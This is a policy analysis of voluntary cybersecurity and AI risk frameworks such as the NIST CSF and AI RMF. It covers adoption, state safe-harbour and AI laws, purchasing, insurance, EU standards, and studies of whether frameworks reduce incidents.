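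Developers' published test results offer a rough check on how far they follow the Measure function of the AI RMF. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compared the results that developers had reported for seven leading models. Nearly all the developers gave results on well-known tests of ability, but most of the entries for tests of safety, fairness and truthfulness were blank. Only one model, Claude Opus 4.5, had results on more than two of these tests. The report notes that the companies test their models internally and often don't publish the results in a comparable form, so an outsider can't tell from a blank entry whether a developer neglected the measurement or just didn't publish it.

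### Who adopts, and how far to trust the answers

Large organisations are only somewhat more likely to use a security framework. In the survey of 338 professionals, 16% of all organisations used none, compared with 10% of those with more than 10,000 employees. The true gap is probably wider, because the survey reached only organisations that employ an IT or security professional, which is unusual for a small firm. DHS and representatives of ten sectors told GAO that organisations might lack the resources to adopt the CSF, and several said that small ones had fewer people and less money to spare. In some small organisations one person handles security alongside other duties, and in others the owners don't believe anyone would attack them.

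NIST thought that some organisations overestimated the work, and cited the six-hour adoptions. This does not really answer the objection, because six hours may be enough to fill in a profile, but a small water utility cannot afford some of the measures in it. DHS, NIST and representatives of five sectors also named a lack of knowledge and skills as a barrier, and EPA still considered it one for utilities in 2022. Small technology firms already have those skills, which could explain why they reported such high use in the DHS survey, though firms interested in security were also more likely to reply.

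For AI, skills seem to be the larger problem. In the AI Index, 59% of respondents named knowledge gaps as an obstacle to responsible-AI work, compared with 48% for budgets and 41% for regulatory uncertainty. This suggests a free framework will help less than it did in cybersecurity, because a company cannot act on an outcome such as "measure bias" if nobody there knows how.

Adoption also varies by industry. Tenable's *NIST Cybersecurity Framework Adoption on the Rise* reported that 88% of organisations in banking and finance used at least one security framework, compared with 87% in information technology, 86% in government, 83% in manufacturing, 77% in education and 61% in healthcare. These figures are now ten years old and cover any framework, including the payment card industry's standard and ISO/IEC 27001. They fit the coordination theory's prediction that use clusters by industry, but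 they would look much the same if banks had more money and stricter supervisors.

Regulation can encourage or discourage adoption of the CSF. Representatives of eight sectors told GAO that existing requirements got in the way of adopting it, and NIST officials agreed that industries with heavy penalties and older compliance rules were less likely to use it. A power company that follows binding security rules and ignores the CSF may be much better protected than a retailer that has a CSF profile.

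Self-reports are also weak evidence of why organisations adopt a framework. According to GAO, organisations in the transport survey that took up the CSF after hearing of it did so because they believed it added value. That was surely true of some, but few companies would tell a government department that they had adopted its framework to head off a law or to look better in court. Organisations also find it hard to separate the CSF's effect from that of everything else they are doing. Seven of the 12 in GAO's interviews said so, and 44% of respondents to the Tenable survey used more than one framework.

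An outside assessor who applied a fixed checklist to a random sample of organizations could answer more of these questions than any questionnaire. EPA came closest, with a fixed checklist and repeated assessments, but its utilities were volunteers and it relied on what they reported. Nobody has done the same for the AI RMF.

Treasury officials had a simpler explanation for low uptake. They believed that financial firms concentrate on what their regulators require and were unlikely to implement the CSF unless regulators made them. The people who wrote the industry's own CSF profile seem to have agreed, since they were still asking regulators to recognise it when GAO reported in 2022.

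## What laws, contracts and insurers add to a voluntary framework

Others besides regulators can attach consequences to a voluntary framework. A president can order agencies to use it, a legislature can shield firms that follow it, a customer can write it into a contract, and an insurer can ask about it before selling a policy. Statutes and contracts are good evidence of what these consequences are but poor evidence of how often anyone faces them, which depends on lawsuits, audits and claims.

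### Orders to federal agencies

In May 2017 President Trump ordered every agency head to use the CSF, "or any successor document", to manage the agency's cyber risk. The order took effect at once and gave each head 90 days to send a risk report to DHS and OMB. The White House said in a fact sheet that agencies should meet "the same high standards recommended for private industry".

An agency that disobeys the order pays no fine, but it faces real pressure because its head answers to the president and to OMB, which also reviews its budget. However, the order did not define "use", so an agency could describe its risks in the CSF's terms and leave its network much as it was. A year later, DHS and OMB still rated most agencies as at risk.

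No president has given agencies such a direct instruction about the AI RMF. In 2023, Senators Jerry Moran and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would have required agencies to use the framework, but it did not pass before that Congress ended.

### Ohio's safe harbour

The president cannot order private firms to follow a cybersecurity framework, so Ohio offered them a reward for good security. Its Data Protection Act, which took effect on 2 November 2018, provides an affirmative defence, meaning that a defendant can defeat a claim by proving additional facts. According to LexisNexis' *Ohio Law Provides Legal Safe Harbor for Compliant Cybersecurity Programs*, it was the first state law to encourage good security this way instead of punishing firms that fall short.

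Almost any organisation that handles personal information can use the defence, including non-profits, banks and universities, wherever they are based. It covers tort claims (claims for wrongful harm, such as negligence) alleging that poor security controls caused a data breach, but not claims for breach of contract.

The Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs* lists the frameworks that qualify. A firm may follow the CSF, either of two NIST control lists (SP 800-171 or SP 800-53), the federal cloud programme FedRAMP, the Center for Internet Security's controls, the ISO/IEC 27000 family, or a combination. A hospital can qualify by conforming to HIPAA's entire security rule, but *Promoting Better Cybersecurity*, a legal analysis of the act, notes that only businesses regulated by HIPAA can take that route. A firm that relies on the payment card industry's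 standard must also follow one of the general frameworks.

Suppose a payroll company in Columbus has 60 employees and uses the CSF. It holds bank details and Social Security numbers for its clients' workers. Thieves get in through a server that still has its factory password and copy the records, and the workers sue for negligence. To use the defence, the company must prove that:

1. It had a written cybersecurity programme with administrative, technical and physical safeguards.
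2. It designed the programme to protect the information against anticipated threats and unauthorised access.
3. The programme's scale suited the company's size, activities and resources, the sensitivity of the data and the cost of security tools.
4. The programme "reasonably conforms" to the current version of the CSF.
5. It complied with the programme.

The fourth point is the hardest to determine. Ohio's legislature explained "reasonably conforms" only by listing frameworks, and the CSF has no passing score. The law firm Vorys warned in *Client Alert: Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation* that conformity may be difficult to prove because frameworks like NIST's have no standard certification process. The company would probably hire an expert to compare its programme with the CSF's outcomes, and the workers would probably hire their own to challenge that comparison.

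The company would probably fail on the fifth point. If its written programme required staff to apply approved settings before any system went live, the factory password proves that they didn't. The company could have left configuration out of its target profile, as the CSF allows, but then it would struggle to meet the second point. Attackers routinely try factory passwords, so a programme that ignored them hardly guarded against anticipated threats. Ohio has therefore set a minimum for programmes based on the CSF, which NIST did not do. This eases much of the worry that a court might accept any use of the CSF as reasonable care.

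Ohio's minimum standard is low in one respect, because it takes the firm's resources into account. The Sedona Conference's formula weighs only the cost of a safeguard against the harm it would prevent to everyone. A struggling company with very sensitive data might therefore qualify for Ohio's defence with safeguards that would be inadequate under the formula.

A firm that could prove all five points would have had a good chance of defeating a negligence claim even without Ohio's law. The law mostly gives the firm a clearer idea in advance of what it will have to show. A firm that ignores the law is no worse off than before, because the law gives nobody a new right to sue.

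No court appears to have published a decision upholding or rejecting Ohio's affirmative defence, although an unreported trial court ruling would be easy to miss. Many data-breach suits settle, or fail early because the victims cannot show an injury, so the defendant never needs the defence. After eight years, lawyers advising Ohio companies still have to guess what "reasonably conforms" means.

Other states copied the idea, some with different rewards. Utah's 2021 law resembles Ohio's. Connecticut's law, passed the same year, only bars punitive damages against firms that follow a listed framework, so victims can still recover their losses. Texas adopted a similar limit in 2025 for businesses with fewer than 250 employees. If liability is meant to make firms careful, limiting only punitive damages is the better design, because firms keep most of their reason to prevent breaches.

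### Purchasing conditions

A customer who wants evidence of security can refuse to buy without it. British ministries do this with Cyber Essentials, and the Pentagon does it with SP 800-171, a list of 110 requirements that is much more specific than the CSF. Contractors scored themselves against the list, on a scale from −203 to 110, and reported the result.

MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant put the true score at −142. The company did not correct its report until June 2023, after the government had subpoenaed it, and in 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the Justice Department's case under the False Claims Act. The act, which prohibits defrauding the government, allows triple damages and gives whistle-blowers a share of what the government recovers.

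This is only one case, and nobody knows how many other scores are wrong by as much, but it shows how a contract changes self-assessment. A firm that exaggerates its CSF profile internally misleads nobody outside, but if it exaggerates to a federal customer, it may have committed fraud. In November 2025 the Pentagon went further and began requiring certification in new contracts. It plans to rely on an outside assessor's score for much of its sensitive work.

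Buyers tend to choose standards and frameworks whose use they can check. A customer can ask an AI supplier for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but a supplier's statement that it "aligns with" the AI RMF gives the customer little to enforce unless the contract spells out what that means. A bank could spell it out by copying entries from the Financial Services AI RMF into the contract.

### Insurance

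An insurer pays when its customer has a breach, so it has a reason to care about the customer's security before selling the policy. It can charge careful firms less, refuse careless ones, or require certain safeguards as a condition of cover. Many cyber policies also cover lawsuits by victims, so the insurer pays for some of the harm to outsiders that the firm might otherwise escape paying for.

Insurers mostly ask about individual controls. Their application forms are likely to include questions about whether the firm uses two-factor authentication for remote access and email, keeps backups away from its main network, and runs software that detects intruders. In 2022, after a ransomware attack on the electronics manufacturer International Control Services, the insurer Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois to cancel the company's policy. Travelers alleged that the company had claimed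 to use two-factor authentication widely but used it only to protect a firewall. The company agreed to give up the policy.

A firm can therefore lose its cover over a wrong answer about one control, whereas it would be hard to prove that a firm had falsely claimed to use the CSF. The CSF may help a firm fill in the form, since its informative references lead to the same controls, but the insurer rewards the firm for having the controls. The link between framework and insurance is more direct in Britain, where small organisations that certify their whole business under Cyber Essentials can get a modest amount of cyber insurance free.

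Insurers have years of claims from ransomware and stolen data, but few claims from AI systems that discriminate or agents that send money to the wrong account. Several large American insurers responded in late 2025 by asking state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording, issued exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. An insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to ask how the customer manages it. A few start-ups now sell AI cover together with audits, but they are too new to have a useful claims record.

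### State laws on AI

Three American states passed laws that show how differently a legislature can treat the AI RMF.

Colorado relied on the AI RMF most. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs and housing. It required companies using these systems to run a programme for managing the risk of discrimination. The programme had to be reasonable in light of the "latest version" of the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework, along with the company's size and the sensitivity of its data. The framework therefore helped define a legal duty, a stronger role than it has in Ohio.

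The act also had a defence for a company that had found and cured its own violation and was "otherwise in compliance with" both the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, or with an equivalent framework. The programme, by contrast, could rest on either document alone. As in Ohio, the defendant carried the burden of proof, so a company relying on the AI RMF would have had to demonstrate compliance with a document that contains no requirements.

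Nobody found out how that would work. A federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). The governor signed a replacement on 14 May, so the 2024 act never took effect (Ropes & Gray, *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care*, 2026). Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to growing fears of over-regulation. The legislature adopted a working group's proposal almost word for word, and Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* credits the new text with removing "vague standards".

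The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, does not name a framework. Companies must tell people when an automated system will materially influence an important decision about them, explain an unfavourable result within 30 days, and offer a human review where that is commercially reasonable. Complying with the act is not a defence under any other law. In a discrimination case, the developer and the user of the system are each responsible for their share of the fault, and the act cancels contract terms that shift liability for a company's own discrimination. A company might still follow the AI RMF so that it has records showing its share was small. Only the state attorney general can enforce the act, and the legislature set aside $46,190 for this, assuming it needs 0.4 of an extra post.

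Texas offers a narrower reward. Its law, in force since 1 January 2026, bans a short list of practices, such as developing AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage suicide. The Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) shields a company from liability if it discovers its own violation through feedback, testing, following state agencies' guidelines, or an internal review. Only the internal review depends on a framework. For it to count, the company must substantially comply with the "most recent version" of NIST's Generative AI Profile, or with another nationally or internationally recognised framework for AI risk.

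A company that attacks its own system to find flaws can therefore use the defence without following any NIST guidance. The law also presumes that all defendants took reasonable care, whether or not they follow a framework, and gives them 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue. Because several of the bans require intent, a company will seldom discover through internal review that it has broken them. Penalties can reach $200,000 for a violation that cannot be fixed, but the framework does little to help a company avoid them.

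The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (Senate Bill 53) applies mainly to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using the most computation. Each must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and describe how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", but the law names no specific framework. The California governor's office (2025) summarised this as a duty to describe how the company "has incorporated" them, which is stronger than the statute. Under the statute's wording, a developer that adopted very little could probably comply by explaining why.

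SB 53 makes a developer's own plan binding, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This makes a voluntary promise enforceable, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less. The state's emergency office may also let developers report serious incidents under a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least as strict as California's rules. A developer that chose this option and then fell short of the guidance would be breaking California law. If NIST's work on AI incidents leads to guidance strict enough to qualify, California could enforce it against developers that chose to report under it, even though the guidance is voluntary under federal law.

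| Law | Position in December 2026 | What it refers to | What a follower gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 | Never took effect | AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, "latest version" of the former | Would have helped to meet a duty, and to defend a cured violation |
| Colorado, 2026 | Starts 1 January 2027 | No framework | Nothing directly |
| Texas, 2025 | In force | Generative AI Profile, "most recent version", or another recognised framework | A defence for violations found by internal review |
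| California, 2025 | In force | National and international standards, without naming any | Nothing directly; developers must describe their approach |

### Whether federal law will override the states

President Trump wants Congress to override state AI laws he considers burdensome. In December 2025 he ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with such laws, but by June 2026 the effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In a March 2026 blueprint, the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development.

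California's act is the most exposed to that plan because it regulates developers. A law professor quoted in the Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) thought the plan could invalidate only parts of the Texas law. States could still decide how they buy AI for their own use, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026), so a state that lost its AI statute could continue to require ISO/IEC 42001 certificates from its suppliers.

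In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. In return, the largest developers would have to publish safety plans like those California requires and hire licensed auditors to check every six months that they were following the plans. Democrats then won both chambers in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan was reworking a related bill so that it would override only state laws that are less strict. By the start of December Congress had passed neither bill, and the state laws remained in force.

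### Europe's harmonised standards

The European Union gives voluntary standards a more formal role. The AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write the technical detail at the European Commission's request. A standard becomes a "harmonised standard" once the Commission accepts it and publishes its reference. A company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching requirements, and a regulator has to overcome that presumption, whereas in Ohio the defendant must persuade a court that it conformed. A company may prove compliance another way, but then it has to make the case itself.

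This only works if the standards exist. The Commission asked for them in 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, which the committees missed. The main high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. In May 2026, EU bodies reached a political agreement on a delay. Unlike NIST, these committees have to reach agreement, and their slowness in writing the voluntary standards delayed the binding law.

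Following ISO/IEC 42001 does not earn the presumption of conformity. The European committees set out to write their own quality-management standard because the AI Act aims to protect the safety and rights of the people each product affects, while the ISO standard leaves an organisation more room to set its own objectives. The AI RMF has no special status in the Act. A multinational company that has followed either framework may find the work useful, but it will have to show a European regulator more than that.

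### Paper compliance and the small firm

The most common complaint about legal rewards is that firms will do only what earns the reward. Florida's legislature passed a safe harbour in 2024, but Governor Ron DeSantis vetoed it, saying it would encourage companies to do the minimum to protect people's data. The worry is reasonable because Ohio's safe harbour requires no outside audit, so the first independent person to read a company's security programme may be a lawyer for the victims after a breach. MORSECORP's score shows how much a company's paperwork can differ from the actual state of its network when nobody checks.

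Supporters reply that most small firms will not adopt a framework for its own sake. GAO heard repeatedly that these firms lacked staff and money, and a legal reward gives an owner who has never thought about security some reason to begin. Ohio lets a firm fit its programme to its size, but the Texas limit on punitive damages suits the smallest firms better. In Texas, a business with fewer than 20 employees qualifies with simple measures such as password rules and staff training, one with 20 to 99 follows a basic set of controls, and larger ones need a full framework such as the CSF.

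But the reply assumes that small firms expect to be sued, and many do not. A shop with six employees may care more about a government contract or cheaper insurance than about punitive damages in a lawsuit it doesn't expect. No well-known study compares adoption before and after Ohio's law, or between Ohio and its neighbours, so the law's supporters cannot show that it led any firm to adopt a framework. The Texas scheme at least limits the harm if the critics are right. The smallest firms it covers must do a few things that a judge can easily verify, and the larger ones still have to pay for the losses they cause.

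The other complaint is that a law freezes a text that its writers meant to change. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation made a version of this complaint in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), objecting that only new legislation can update SB 53. It wanted federal agencies to have the power to start formal standard-setting and hold companies to the result. California did require annual advice on updating the act, but only on its definitions, such as which models count as "frontier" models.

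### When the framework changes

Ohio's law refers to the "current version" of the CSF, so its requirements change when NIST revises the framework, without a new vote in the legislature. Firms have one year to conform after NIST publishes a final revision. NIST published version 2.0 on 26 February 2024, so a firm relying on the CSF had until 26 February 2025. A company that had satisfied version 1.1 but did nothing about the new Govern function could have lost its defence that day.

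Version 2.0 also caused a smaller problem. Ohio's statute still uses the framework's old title and, unlike the 2017 order, does not include the words "any successor document". A court would very likely treat version 2.0 as a revision of the same framework, but a victim's lawyer could argue otherwise, so a careful company would follow two of the listed frameworks.

The same question could arise in Texas if NIST puts "super intelligence" in the title of the next edition of the Generative AI Profile, because Texas law cites the profile by its full title. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* warned of trouble if federal terms diverge from those in state laws and industry standards. The Texas law also accepts other recognised frameworks, which would cover a renamed profile, but it has no grace period. As soon as NIST published a new version, a company relying on the old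 one would have to argue that it substantially complied with the new one too, or that the old one still counted as a recognised framework.

A change to a framework's substance would be harder to deal with. Colorado's 2024 act was meant to prevent discrimination by AI systems, and it measured companies against the latest AI RMF. If the act had taken effect and NIST had then removed the material on fairness, a company could have conformed to a framework that no longer mentioned that harm. The act required other frameworks to be at least as strict as its own rules before they could support the defence, but it set no such condition for the AI RMF, evidently because its drafters trusted NIST to keep the framework strict enough.

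Legislatures could refer to a dated version of a framework and let a state official approve each new version after public comment. Companies would know which text applied, and a White House edit would not automatically change state law. The official might fall years behind, as Ohio's legislature has in updating the CSF's title. Colorado's 2024 act let the attorney general designate additional frameworks but not reject a new version of the one the act already named.

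## Whether users of security frameworks suffer fewer incidents

Ohio's safe harbour and Britain's purchasing rules both assume that an organisation following a recognised security scheme is less likely to suffer a breach. Yet when researchers use ordinary survey data to compare organisations that follow a scheme with those that don't, they often find that the ones with more safeguards report more attacks. Few conclude that safeguards do harm, because many organisations buy them just after an attack, and those that attract the most attackers have the most reason to buy.

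### Why simple counts mislead

The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) follows the same medium-sized and large businesses and high-income charities from year to year, so it can show what they do after an attack. Organisations that reported a harmful incident at their first interview, such as one that cut off access to files or took staff away from their usual work, were more likely to have improved their adherence to all five Cyber Essentials controls by their second. Organisations with only minor incidents showed no clear change.

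The harmed organisations were also more likely to report a new harmful incident at the second interview (57%) than organisations that had reported no incident at the first (16%). Data from the second interview alone would therefore show improved safeguards and new harm in many of the same organisations.

A made-up example shows how badly a comparison of incident rates can mislead. Suppose attackers favour 200 firms out of 1,000. Each of the 200 has a 60% chance of an incident in a year, and each of the other 800 has a 10% chance. In the first year, 120 of the favoured firms and 80 of the others have an incident. All 200 victims then buy safeguards that cut their risk by a third. In the second year, about 53 of them have an incident, a rate of 27%. Of the 800 firms that bought nothing, 120 have one, a rate of 15%. The buyers' incident rate is nearly twice that of the other firms, even though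 the safeguards reduced every buyer's risk.

In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues cite two studies of American hospitals that show why the timing of security investment matters. Angst and others found that hospitals that invested more in security were more likely to have had a breach. Kwon and Johnson separated early investment from late and found that hospitals that invested before any breach were less likely to suffer one afterwards.

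Careful firms may be the most likely to adopt a framework, which can also make it look more effective than it is. Better security can distort incident counts in the other direction, because it helps people notice attacks. In a British survey, 64% of Cyber Essentials users agreed that certification made them better at identifying a common attack. If an organisation starts recording break-ins it used to miss, its security will seem to have got worse.

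### The Israeli survey

Israel's Central Bureau of Statistics surveyed 2,500 private firms in 2020 and 2021 for the Israel National Cyber Directorate. Firms were required to reply, and 2,020 did, so the survey largely avoided the low response that weakened the American surveys of CSF users. It covered firms with more than 10 employees but left out finance, health, education and agriculture, which have their own regulators.

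On the questionnaire, firms reported which of 20 listed safeguards they used, whether they had had to handle a cyber attack in the previous 12 months, and whether they knew of guidance the directorate had published in June 2017. Of the 993 firms that knew of the guidance, 384 said they had implemented it in full. The other 609 had implemented it partly or not at all.

According to NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Success Story* (2020) about the directorate, that guidance "adopts" the CSF and takes most of its controls from NIST's SP 800-53. The guidance is more detailed than the CSF, with over 140 pages and explanations, examples and templates for each control. It is voluntary for most firms, but Israel requires its government offices and companies that handle hazardous materials to use it. Gandal and colleagues did not separate companies that had to follow the guidance from those that chose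 to.

To deal with the timing problem, they used an instrumental variable, which is something that changes how many safeguards a firm has but has no other connection with whether the firm suffers an incident. Suppose a government held a lottery and sent a security manual to the winning firms. The winners would add a few safeguards for a reason unrelated to past attacks. If they then had fewer incidents than the losers, the extra safeguards would be responsible. Dividing the fall in incidents by the number of extra safeguards would give the average effect of one safeguard.

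Gandal and colleagues used full implementation of the 2017 guidance in place of the lottery. They reasoned that firms that fully implemented it had probably installed their safeguards earlier than other firms, because firms had about two years to act on the guidance before the period the survey covered.

The published averages allow a rough version of the calculation. Implementers averaged 15.8 safeguards and the other firms 14.7. About 42% of implementers had handled an incident, compared with 49% of the others. Dividing the 7-point gap by the 1.1 extra safeguards gives a share of firms with incidents roughly 6 percentage points lower per safeguard, before adjusting for any other difference between the two groups.

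The full regressions adjust for revenue, number of employees, industry, use of cloud services and other factors. The table shows the change in a firm's chance of having to handle an incident. The ranges in the last column are the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

| Measure of security | Ignoring timing | Using the instrument | Approximate 95% range with the instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
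| Each extra safeguard, out of 20 | 2.3 points higher | 4.7 points lower | 10.2 lower to 0.8 higher |
| Having all six basic safeguards | 9.5 points higher | 37.9 points lower | 81 lower to 5 higher |

The six basic safeguards are a strong password policy, prompt updates, two-factor authentication, malware detection, software that its maker still supports, and encryption. The instrument reverses the sign of both estimates, as expected if firms buy safeguards after attacks. But both ranges are very wide and include zero. The p-value is 0.09, so if safeguards had no effect, chance alone would produce an estimate at least this far from zero about one time in eleven. Gandal and colleagues call this significant and point out that a one-tailed test gives a value below 0.05. A one-tailed test counts only results in the expected direction, so it is persuasive only to readers who had already ruled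 out an effect in the opposite direction.

The regressions also predict what safeguards would do for the firms most at risk, which are large, earn a lot, sell online and use cloud services. Adopting all six basic safeguards lowers such a firm's predicted chance of an incident from 80% to 42%. Having 18 of the 20 safeguards instead of 13 lowers it from 81% to 58%.

These predictions should not be applied to small firms. The model subtracts the same number of percentage points from every firm's risk, whatever its starting level. A firm with none of the listed risk factors starts at about 26%, and the six safeguards would take it to an impossible minus 12%.

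### Whether implementation works only through the safeguards

The calculation is sound only if implementing the guidance affects incidents solely through the safeguards on the list. Gandal and colleagues published figures that allow a partial check. If the guidance worked only by changing the number of safeguards, firms with similar numbers of safeguards should have similar incident rates whether or not they had implemented it.

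| Safeguards in use | Incident rate, full implementation | Incident rate, partial or none |
|---|---|---|
| All six basic safeguards | 47% | 65% |
| Not all six | 38% | 41% |
| More than 15 of the 20 | 47% | 59% |
| Fewer than 15 | 28% | 33% |

Among firms with all six basic safeguards, implementers had an incident rate 18 points lower than the other firms. Gandal and colleagues attribute this to many of the other firms having added the safeguards after the attack they reported.

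Another possible explanation is that implementers do useful things that the questionnaire missed. The researchers interpret full implementation as a sign that a firm is "vigilant", and a vigilant firm probably trains its staff, reads its security alerts and sets up its safeguards properly. If some of the benefit comes from those habits, the calculation overstates the effect of each of the 20 safeguards. The survey did not record when firms installed each safeguard, so it can't show which explanation accounts for more of the gap.

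Vigilance is a bigger problem for judging whether the guidance itself helped. Firms chose whether to implement it, and a vigilant firm might have been just as safe without it. Gandal and colleagues argue that the choice was effectively random because implementers and other firms were alike in most respects. For example, 24% of implementers and 25% of the others were in high-tech industries. But 41% of implementers were international firms, compared with 47% of the others, and the regressions do not adjust for that difference.

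Some firms may have implemented the guidance because of an attack, which would bias the results in the opposite direction by making the safeguards look less useful than they are. Gandal and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore consider their estimates conservative.

The survey asked whether a firm had to "handle" an attack, including failed attempts. Only about a tenth of the firms that had handled an incident reported any harm, too few for Gandal and colleagues to analyse. The results therefore concern how often a firm's staff have to deal with attackers, not how often the firm loses money or data.

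The simple gap of 7 points between implementers and other firms is the survey's closest measure of the effect of using a framework based on the CSF. The gap may understate the effect, because the comparison group includes firms that had implemented part of the guidance, or overstate it, because implementers were probably more careful to begin with. The survey makes it likely that security safeguards reduce incidents, but it is much weaker evidence that the guidance reduced them.

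### The Maryland test of CSF practices

Researchers at the University of Maryland's business school tested whether companies that followed the CSF's practices more fully had fewer breaches. According to the university's *UMD-Smith Delivers Pioneering Cybersecurity Research* (2017), they analysed 153 companies that had assessed themselves through an online portal. The companies reported 163 breaches between 2014 and 2017. The researchers ran a separate regression for each question about security practices.

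Comparing 175 questions with five outcomes gives 875 possible tests. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time, so about 44 of these tests would pass on average even if none of the practices had any effect. The number of significant results is therefore more informative than the list of practices that produced them. Chance could explain 50 significant results, but it would be a poor explanation for 300.

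The number of chance results could also be far from 44, because the tests are not independent. A company that keeps a good inventory of its devices probably also controls who can log in to them, so a chance result for one practice is likely to come with chance results for several others. For the same reason, a regression on a single practice can't show that the practice matters, because it may only identify companies that take security seriously in general.

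The standard correction requires stronger evidence from each test. Dividing 5% by 875 gives a threshold of about 0.006%, which few real effects could meet in a sample of 153 companies. Researchers can instead combine the answers into one score and test it once, much as Gandal and colleagues did when they counted safeguards.

The university's announcement described the result as the first statistical evidence that certain practices "can reduce" specific breaches. *Defending digital supply chains* (2022), the later journal article, made the safer claim that practices "strongly correlated" with control of some types of breach. Buying security after a breach would link good practices to more breaches, so it cannot easily explain this correlation, but a selection effect or chance could. The Maryland results help suggest which CSF practices deserve a proper test.

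### Cyber Essentials and the insurance figure

In her October 2024 speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, Clark, then Britain's cyber security minister, said that organisations certified under the Cyber Essentials scheme were 92% less likely to make a claim on their insurance than uncertified ones. She added that the government had always believed the scheme worked and "can now prove that it does". The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body behind the scheme, cites the figure in its *Cyber Essentials brochure* as evidence that it chose the right five controls. A UK government press release repeated the figure in February 2026 with the words "proving it works".

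The UK government has been much less clear about how the 92% figure was calculated. Its *Summary of research on the economic impact of cyber attacks* (2025) gives the figure with a footnote that refers readers to certificate statistics and the scheme's home page, but not to a method. The best description is of an earlier version of the figure. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the government commissioned, reports an NCSC figure of 80% fewer claims in 2022, compared with organisations that had the same insurance policy but no certificate.

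Comparing holders of the same policy helps, because both groups can claim for the same things. However, the evaluation does not give the number of claims or compare the two groups by size or industry. It is also unclear who holds this policy without a certificate. IASME's *Cyber Liability Insurance*, a page from the company that runs the scheme, says that cover comes with certification for organisations with a turnover of up to £20 million, and that they can opt out if they already have a policy. If the comparison group bought the policy separately, it may include firms that expected incidents.

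Organisations that get insurance as part of a package may also be less likely to use it. The cover is worth only £25,000, and some may forget they have it. In Pye Tait's survey, 5% of scheme users had never heard of the insurance or said nobody had offered it, and another 5% were unsure whether they had it. In a feature on cyber insurance, Assured (2025) reported a government finding that policyholders rarely claim even when eligible, because of concerns about cost.

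Suppose certified organisations are half as likely to be targeted and half as likely to claim after an attack. Those two differences would produce 75% fewer claims. To reach a 92% reduction, the controls would have to prevent about 68% of the remaining incidents, which is still a large effect.

The size of the reduction is the best argument for taking the figure seriously. A 92% reduction means that certified organisations claim at about a twelfth of the rate of the others, and ordinary differences between firms may not be enough to explain that. In the Israeli survey, more than 80% of large, high-earning firms in risky industries with a big online presence had handled an incident, compared with 20% of small firms with little online presence, a fourfold gap between two extremes. Even if certified and uncertified policyholders differed that much, the controls would still have to cut claims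 by about two-thirds to explain the rest of the difference.

The argument holds only if there were enough claims to make the percentage reliable. When the reported figure rose from 80% to 92% fewer claims, the claim rate of certified organisations fell from 20% of the comparison group's rate to 8%, and the government has not explained why. If certified organisations had made only ten claims in one year, six fewer the next would be enough to produce that change. Publishing the number of policies and claims in each group, by size and industry, would answer most of these questions.

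### What the Cyber Essentials evaluation measured

Technical tests suggest that the five controls can work. Pye Tait Consulting cites research by Such and others in which the controls dealt with 99% of 200 vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit from the internet. In a later test based on the systems of 20 small and medium-sized firms, the controls dealt fully with 69% of 137 vulnerabilities and partly with another 29%.

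These tests show what the controls can do when in place, but not how many organisations keep them in place between annual assessments or how often attackers use other methods. In the longitudinal survey, 56% of businesses reported criminals impersonating the organisation or its staff in emails or online, and a firewall does little to stop an employee from paying a convincing fake invoice.

Pye Tait measured confidence and behaviour rather than counting attacks, because it reasoned that attacks may be rare and that organisations may not want to disclose them. It surveyed 606 organisations that held or had once held a certificate and 516 that had never held one.

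It recruited the two groups in different ways. The bodies that issue certificates emailed the online survey to organisations they had assessed, and nobody knows how many received it. For the other group, interviewers phoned 8,845 organisations and got 491 replies, a response rate of 6%, and another 25 organisations answered online. Pye Tait weighted the second group so that its mix of organisation sizes and UK nations resembled the first group's, but said it could not match the groups in more detail.

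Most users (82%) were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. But Pye Tait also asked how fully they would have adopted each control if they had never become certified, on a scale from 1 to 10, and the averages ranged from 8.4 for security updates to 9.2 for firewalls. If users are right, certification changed little of what they did, and any difference in their insurance claims comes mostly from the kind of organisations they already were.

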